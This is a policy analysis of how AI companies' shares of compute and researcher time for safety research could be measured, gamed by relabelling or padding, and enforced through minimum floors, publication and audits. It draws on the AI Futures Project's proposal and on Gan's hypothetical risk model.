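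Our laboratory starts with a time share of 15% and a compute share of 3.4%. Suppose 50 of its capability researchers train products with human feedback, using 250 units of compute, and the laboratory decides to call this safety research. The time share rises to 20% and the compute share to 9.1%, though everyone is doing the same work as before. Both shares depend on the same labels, so one change in the labelling rule can raise both, and a rise in one is not independent confirmation of a rise in the other.

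Now suppose the laboratory hires 50 safety researchers and adds 1,000 units of compute to its capability training. The time share rises to 19%. The compute share falls to 2.9% if the new people are designers who use 0.1 units each, and to 2.8% if they are experimenters who receive no extra chips. Nobody could tell a healthy expansion of design work from a shortage of chips from these figures, but the laboratory's records of refused compute requests would probably show the difference.

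The opposite pattern can hide an even larger change. If the laboratory replaces the 100 safety designers with $50 million worth of agents, the time share falls to 5.6% and the compute share rises to 4.3%. If it instead gives up design work and spends the $50 million on one more safety experiment, both shares and safety's share of spending are the same as with the agents. The compute categories that Chan and colleagues propose would help distinguish the two cases if the laboratory applied them to safety research separately, because internal inference would rise by 50 units in the first case and stay flat in the second. The laboratory would still have to check that the agents were doing design work.

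When both shares fall, the amounts matter most. If the laboratory cuts its safety research by a third, from 150 people and 150 units of compute to 100 of each, the time share drops to 10.5% and the compute share to 2.3%. The shares would be the same if it doubled its capability research and expanded safety research by a third, to 200 people and 200 units. A critic could object to either decision, but only the first reduces safety research.

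OpenAI and Anthropic have each published only part of the data needed to use the table. OpenAI has published the growth in its safety workweeks, and Anthropic has published a compute share. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint. We could then at least see whether the compute share is rising or falling, as long as each figure covers more than a single week.

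## Minimum compute shares as a rule

A compute floor is a rule that at least a given share of a company's compute must go to a stated use. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a similar but voluntary commitment. A company that publishes a low share for safety research risks some bad press, while a company below a legal minimum could face a fine or lose its permission to train new models. It would then have a strong reason to raise the figure in whatever way cost it least, which may not be to do more safety research.

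### How a company could meet a floor

Suppose our invented laboratory uses 5,600 units of compute to serve customers, on top of its 4,400 units for research. Safety researchers use 150 of the total of 10,000 units, or 1.5%. If the government then requires a minimum share of 5%, the laboratory has to give them another 350 units.

The laboratory could start by relabelling existing work. It already uses 250 units to train products with human feedback, and if monitoring takes 2% of the compute used to serve customers, that is another 112. Counting both as safety research brings the total to 512 units, which meets the floor without any new experiments. A strict definition would prevent this, but somebody has to write one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of open guidelines for counting AI compute, and it considers it unresolved which activities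 should count.

Even under a strict definition of safety research, the laboratory could pad its experiments by repeating each one many times, using the largest model where a small one would do, or leaving slow code unfixed. The work would still be safety research, so the labels would pass an audit. An auditor couldn't simply forbid repetition, because some repetition is good science. A floor also removes the reward for saving compute. If the designers found a way to avoid a 40-unit experiment, a laboratory that was only just meeting the floor would have to use those 40 units on other safety research.

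Work that doesn't count toward the floor would probably suffer. A designer uses 0.1 units a year, so the laboratory would need 3,500 new designers to add 350 units. A few large experiments would add as much, and a manager with a deadline would choose them.

### The AI Futures Project's floors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed two minimum compute shares as one way for the US government to slow AI development. In its example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference (running finished models for customers) and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research, including the AI systems that help with it. In our laboratory, capability research would drop from 4,250 units to 500.

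The 70% floor would let companies keep earning money while keeping most of their chips away from capability research. One loophole is that a customer could use the compute to generate training data and sell that data to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with roughly the access of a privileged employee would check where the compute went.

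The 25% floor is harder to enforce because a good deal of research serves both safety and capability. A regulator also knows much less about the work than the company does. The proposal avoids asking the regulator to tell the two apart and relies on publication, in four steps:

1. The floor starts at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spend all of it on capability research.
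2. Companies publish the results of every job that runs on this compute. They also publish the code, except for parts that auditors or officials have agreed to exempt in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Safety researchers can ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress gets published.
4. The government adjusts these terms until the compute produces safety progress without too much capability progress, then raises the floor to, say, 25%.

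A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try out a safety floor of 5% to 20% soon, mainly to work out the details of publication. It is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI systems can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

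### What publication would deter

If a company used its safety compute for capability research, it would have to pay for the work and share the results with its competitors. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and its result would earn the company $30 million if kept secret. If competitors can copy the result, it may earn the company only $2 million, and the company has no financial reason to run the experiment.

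This argument is weaker when the company has to use the compute anyway to meet the floor. It then spends the $10 million whatever it runs, so it will compare the $2 million with what it would earn from a safety experiment, which could be nothing. Publication greatly reduces the reward for disguised capability research but may not eliminate it.

Requiring publication would work well against some relabelling, because our laboratory would have to show competitors how it trains its products to count its 250 units of training from human feedback. The requirement would do little against padding, because a company loses nothing by publishing twenty nearly identical experiments. If the auditors checked only that the work was public, a company could fill its quota with research on weather forecasting. Somebody would still have to judge whether the work was about safety, although nobody would have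 to prove that it had no effect on capability.

Outsiders could help with that judgement. In July 2026 a METR employee argued for openness on the blog Planned Obsolescence, in response to an earlier, more radical plan to open up all AI research. If everyone could see the research, the employee wrote, a rule would not have to cover every edge case, because researchers at rival companies would notice when someone broke its spirit. The employee also acknowledged that full openness would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets. A 25% floor would expose far less, but outsiders couldn't see what the company did with the rest of its compute.

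The AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication could make safety research less relevant. A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its newest code and algorithms out of them, so its researchers would study simpler or older systems than the ones that most need the work. Requiring more publication would strengthen the deterrent but worsen this problem, and the group is unsure how much to require. Some safety research also depends on keeping information secret, such as the questions in an evaluation or the details of a safeguard. Exemptions could cover both, but each would require the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

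The group considers one alternative competitive with its own proposal. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company could gain by building any capability insights into its best models, and the size of the floor would depend on those estimates. Safety researchers could then work with the newest code. But the auditors would have to value ideas that nobody had used yet, which is difficult even for the company.

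Nobody has measured how much safety research advances capability, and the estimates would matter a great deal. When the AI Futures Project modelled its floors, it assumed that the safety compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research, which is the same share the floors allow for capability research itself. If the real side effect were twice as large, two-thirds of capability progress would come from compute labelled as safety research.

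### Objections and alternatives

Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether the government has the power to require minimum compute shares. The post claims that the government could make companies slow down today with little preparation. One reader replied that no federal law mentions how companies divide their compute. The reader argued that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and that courts might not let officials use it to make data centres do less. Passing a new law and writing detailed rules could take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. So the floors might take a long time to arrive unless a disaster prompts Congress to act quickly. A voluntary trial could begin sooner.

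Another commenter noted that METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary, and that a company could narrow such access as soon as an audit seemed likely to limit its training. This is a serious problem because both versions of the safety floor depend on auditors who can see the records. Another reply compared AI companies with banks, which can't turn examiners away because examiners have a legal right to enter. A floor would need a similar right for auditors, with penalties for companies that refused them.

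One reader wanted to reserve part of the safety compute for research on whether AI systems can suffer. That might not count as safety research if the term covers only harm to people. A mandatory minimum share would turn this kind of disagreement over definitions into a legal dispute about who had complied.

The Institute for Progress would not set a fixed minimum share now. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. If companies crossed that level, the government would give them incentives to move compute and talent to safety research, protecting society, or serving customers. The institute also suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation sign contracts with companies to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. A subsidy would pay for particular projects, so a company would gain little by overstating its total safety compute,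 though it might still present capability research as safety research to get the money. The institute doubts that anyone could enforce a rule allowing a certain kind of training only for alignment, because compliance "may be impossible to verify in principle".

### Gan's model

The AI Futures floors would take compute away from capability research and give more of it to both safety research and customers. Gan asks whether capability research or customers should give up the compute that safety research needs. His model starts from the assumed split described earlier: 50% of compute for capability research (*x*), 5% for safety research (*s*) and 45% for customers (*i*). However the company changes these shares,

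x + s + i = 1.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when AI systems can do all software engineering, to 1, when they outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do faster research. Because of the square root, halving the share for capability research slows it to 71% of its former speed. The whole period then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

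Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)),

where σ is the knowledge gained per month when safety has its original 5%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. It might come from studying models already in use, for instance. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

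The monthly risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S).

Here *h* is the risk of spending another month at a given capability level, and *k* is the risk of each step up. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk, so knowledge gained early protects the company for longer. If *H* is the total of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

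That probability is 75% if the company keeps its original shares, a figure Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. He then set σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%, his interpretation of another of the group's judgements. He also limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

Within that limit, customers could give up enough compute to raise safety's share to a steady 14.8%, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability would fall to 51% if the company front-loaded the safety compute, starting with more than a third of all compute and lowering the share in stages to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. If the initial probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

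These results follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. One of those assumptions is that safety research works, because Gan chose σ to match a judgement that a pause would help a lot.

Gan's result on timing is still relevant to the AI Futures plan, which starts with a 5% floor and raises it later. A trial that began well before the dangerous period would be consistent with both the result and the plan, since the floor could be high by the time that period started. A slow start during the period would waste the months when, in Gan's model, customers lose least from safety compute and it protects against the most future risk. The AI Futures Project thinks that time late in the period is more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with alignment, which Gan's baseline leaves out. He finds that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive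 over the period before it could make sense to raise its compute relative to customers'.

### Who should give up the compute

Gan compares the two sources by how much risk they remove for each unit of service that customers lose. Capability research should give up the compute if

risk removed ÷ services lost, when capability research pays > risk removed ÷ services lost, when customers pay.

At the steady 14.8% share, compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than the same amount taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

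If customers can use all of those chips, the ratio is 0.084 when the compute comes from customers and 0.062 when it comes from capability research, so it should come from customers. If customers can't use any of the chips, they lose less by waiting. The ratio for capability research then rises to 0.111, and it becomes the better source. The better source changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute at the end of the period.

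That break-even point depends on how much safety progress needs dedicated compute. The table gives three cases. The middle column applies Gan's learning equation to the AI Futures floor.

| Share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Extra learning per month from raising safety's compute share from 5% to 25% | Capability research should pay if customers can use less than |
|---|---|---|
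| Half (Gan's baseline) | 62% | 63.5% of compute |
| Three-quarters | 31% | 75.2% |
| Nine-tenths | 12% | 116.0% |

Customers can use at most 95% of the compute, because 5% is reserved for safety research. So in the last case, the compute should always come from capability research. If design work is that important, most of the benefit of the AI Futures floors would come from cutting capability research to 5%, and the 25% for safety would matter much less.

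The model doesn't include researchers, so it can't be used to compare either option with hiring more designers. Its result also depends on how much customers value the services they lose and on how much compute capability research starts with. If capability research starts with more than 64%, it should always be the one to give up compute. Gan argues that Anthropic is probably above that level, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and safety research, so capability research could be below 64%.

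Under Gan's equation for capability, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 5%, as the AI Futures floors would, would stretch the period from 18 months to about 33. If the safety compute advanced capability as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the period would last about 28 months. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, to represent the risk that a rival catches up. On his assumptions, the floors would stay within that limit only because safety compute also advances capability, a side effect that publication is meant to discourage.

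Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research, to see how much a regulator would lose by choosing the shares before knowing which set was true. In the ten sets where safety work doesn't advance capability, the probability of catastrophe was never more than 0.3 percentage points above what an informed regulator could have achieved with fixed shares. Where it does, the difference reached 5.9 points, even when customers could use all the freed chips and the limit on their losses was 11.5%. This is a good argument for having auditors estimate capability gains, whichever version of the safety floor a government chooses.

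### What a floor does to design work

The 100 designers in our laboratory together use 10 units of compute, which is 2% of what a 5% floor requires and 0.4% of what a 25% floor requires. If the laboratory dismissed them all, it could still comply by making one experiment slightly larger.

The pressure towards large experiments would grow over time. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed percentage requires four times as much safety compute after a year. No company could find four times as many experienced designers that quickly.

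However, a floor could help designers if a shortage of chips was holding back their colleagues. We supposed earlier that the laboratory's safety researchers had good uses for 510 units but received only 150. A 5% floor would give them 500, so the experimenters could run nearly everything they had planned and the designers would see their ideas tested. A floor would also make it much harder for executives to refuse a team's requests for compute, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did.

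A 25% floor would give the same people 2,500 units, about 2,000 more than they have plans for. Some of the 850 capability researchers would probably move to safety, since they would have less than an eighth of their former compute, and some might become good designers. But others could continue capability research that needs few chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently even if all compute went to customers. Limits on capability compute and minimum shares for safety both fail to account for design work.

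The laboratory could also use the extra compute to run research agents. At $22 an hour, 2,000 units would pay for about 90 million agent-hours, more than 500 times what the designers work in a year. If agents could do design work well, a compute floor would pay for a lot of it, though the floor still wouldn't measure the time people spent directing the agents.

### Repairs

A floor on spending would count wages as well as chips. Each new designer would add $0.6 million (a $0.5 million salary and $0.1 million of compute), so the laboratory could add $350 million of safety spending by hiring about 580 designers, rather than the 3,500 it would need if only compute counted. The proposed requirement that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethics would set a floor of this kind. But a company can change its reported spending by changing what it charges its own teams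 for chips. Many managers would also find it quicker to run a large experiment than to hire hundreds of people.

A minimum share of researcher time would count designers' work in full. But the company could meet it by moving its weakest researchers to safety, or by hiring people and giving them no chips. The rule would also constrain the company less as agents took over capability research. In the earlier example, the laboratory halved its capability staff, which raised safety's share of researcher time from 15% to 26%. That would meet a 20% minimum without any more safety research.

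Setting both floors at once would close some of these gaps. If the laboratory had to give safety 5% of its compute and 20% of its researchers' time, it couldn't comply by padding experiments or by hiring people without giving them chips. It could still comply by relabelling its training from human feedback as safety work. That training uses 250 units of compute and 50 researchers, and together with the monitoring it would bring the laboratory to 5.1% of compute and exactly 20% of researcher time. A double floor would therefore still need either publication or auditors who check the labels.

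Donating compute to outside researchers would give it to people who don't profit when the company's models improve, but the quantity would be a problem. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, a quarter of its compute would cost about $4.5 billion a year, or roughly $7.5 million for each of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's worldwide count. Even a 5% donation would come to about $1.5 million per researcher. Theorists would have little use for the compute, and experimenters would often need access to the company's newest models as well as its chips.

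Companies could help design work more by giving part of the donation in cash. If our laboratory met its shortfall of 350 units with 315 units of compute and $35 million, the cash would pay 70 designers for a year. An independent body would have to choose who received the cash, because otherwise the company could favour groups that were unlikely to criticise it.

To discourage padding, a government could let companies save unused safety compute for later. A team that needed only 300 of its 500 units this year could use the other 200 when it had a better experiment. Companies would have to use the saved compute within a year or so. Otherwise they could put off the whole commitment, as the wording of OpenAI's pledge allowed.

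The percentages would also need regular review. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* recommends this for rules that use compute to judge how capable a model is, because compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. For a safety floor, reviewers could check how much of the compute sat idle, how many requests safety teams had to withdraw or scale down, and whether the number of people doing design work had fallen since the floor took effect.
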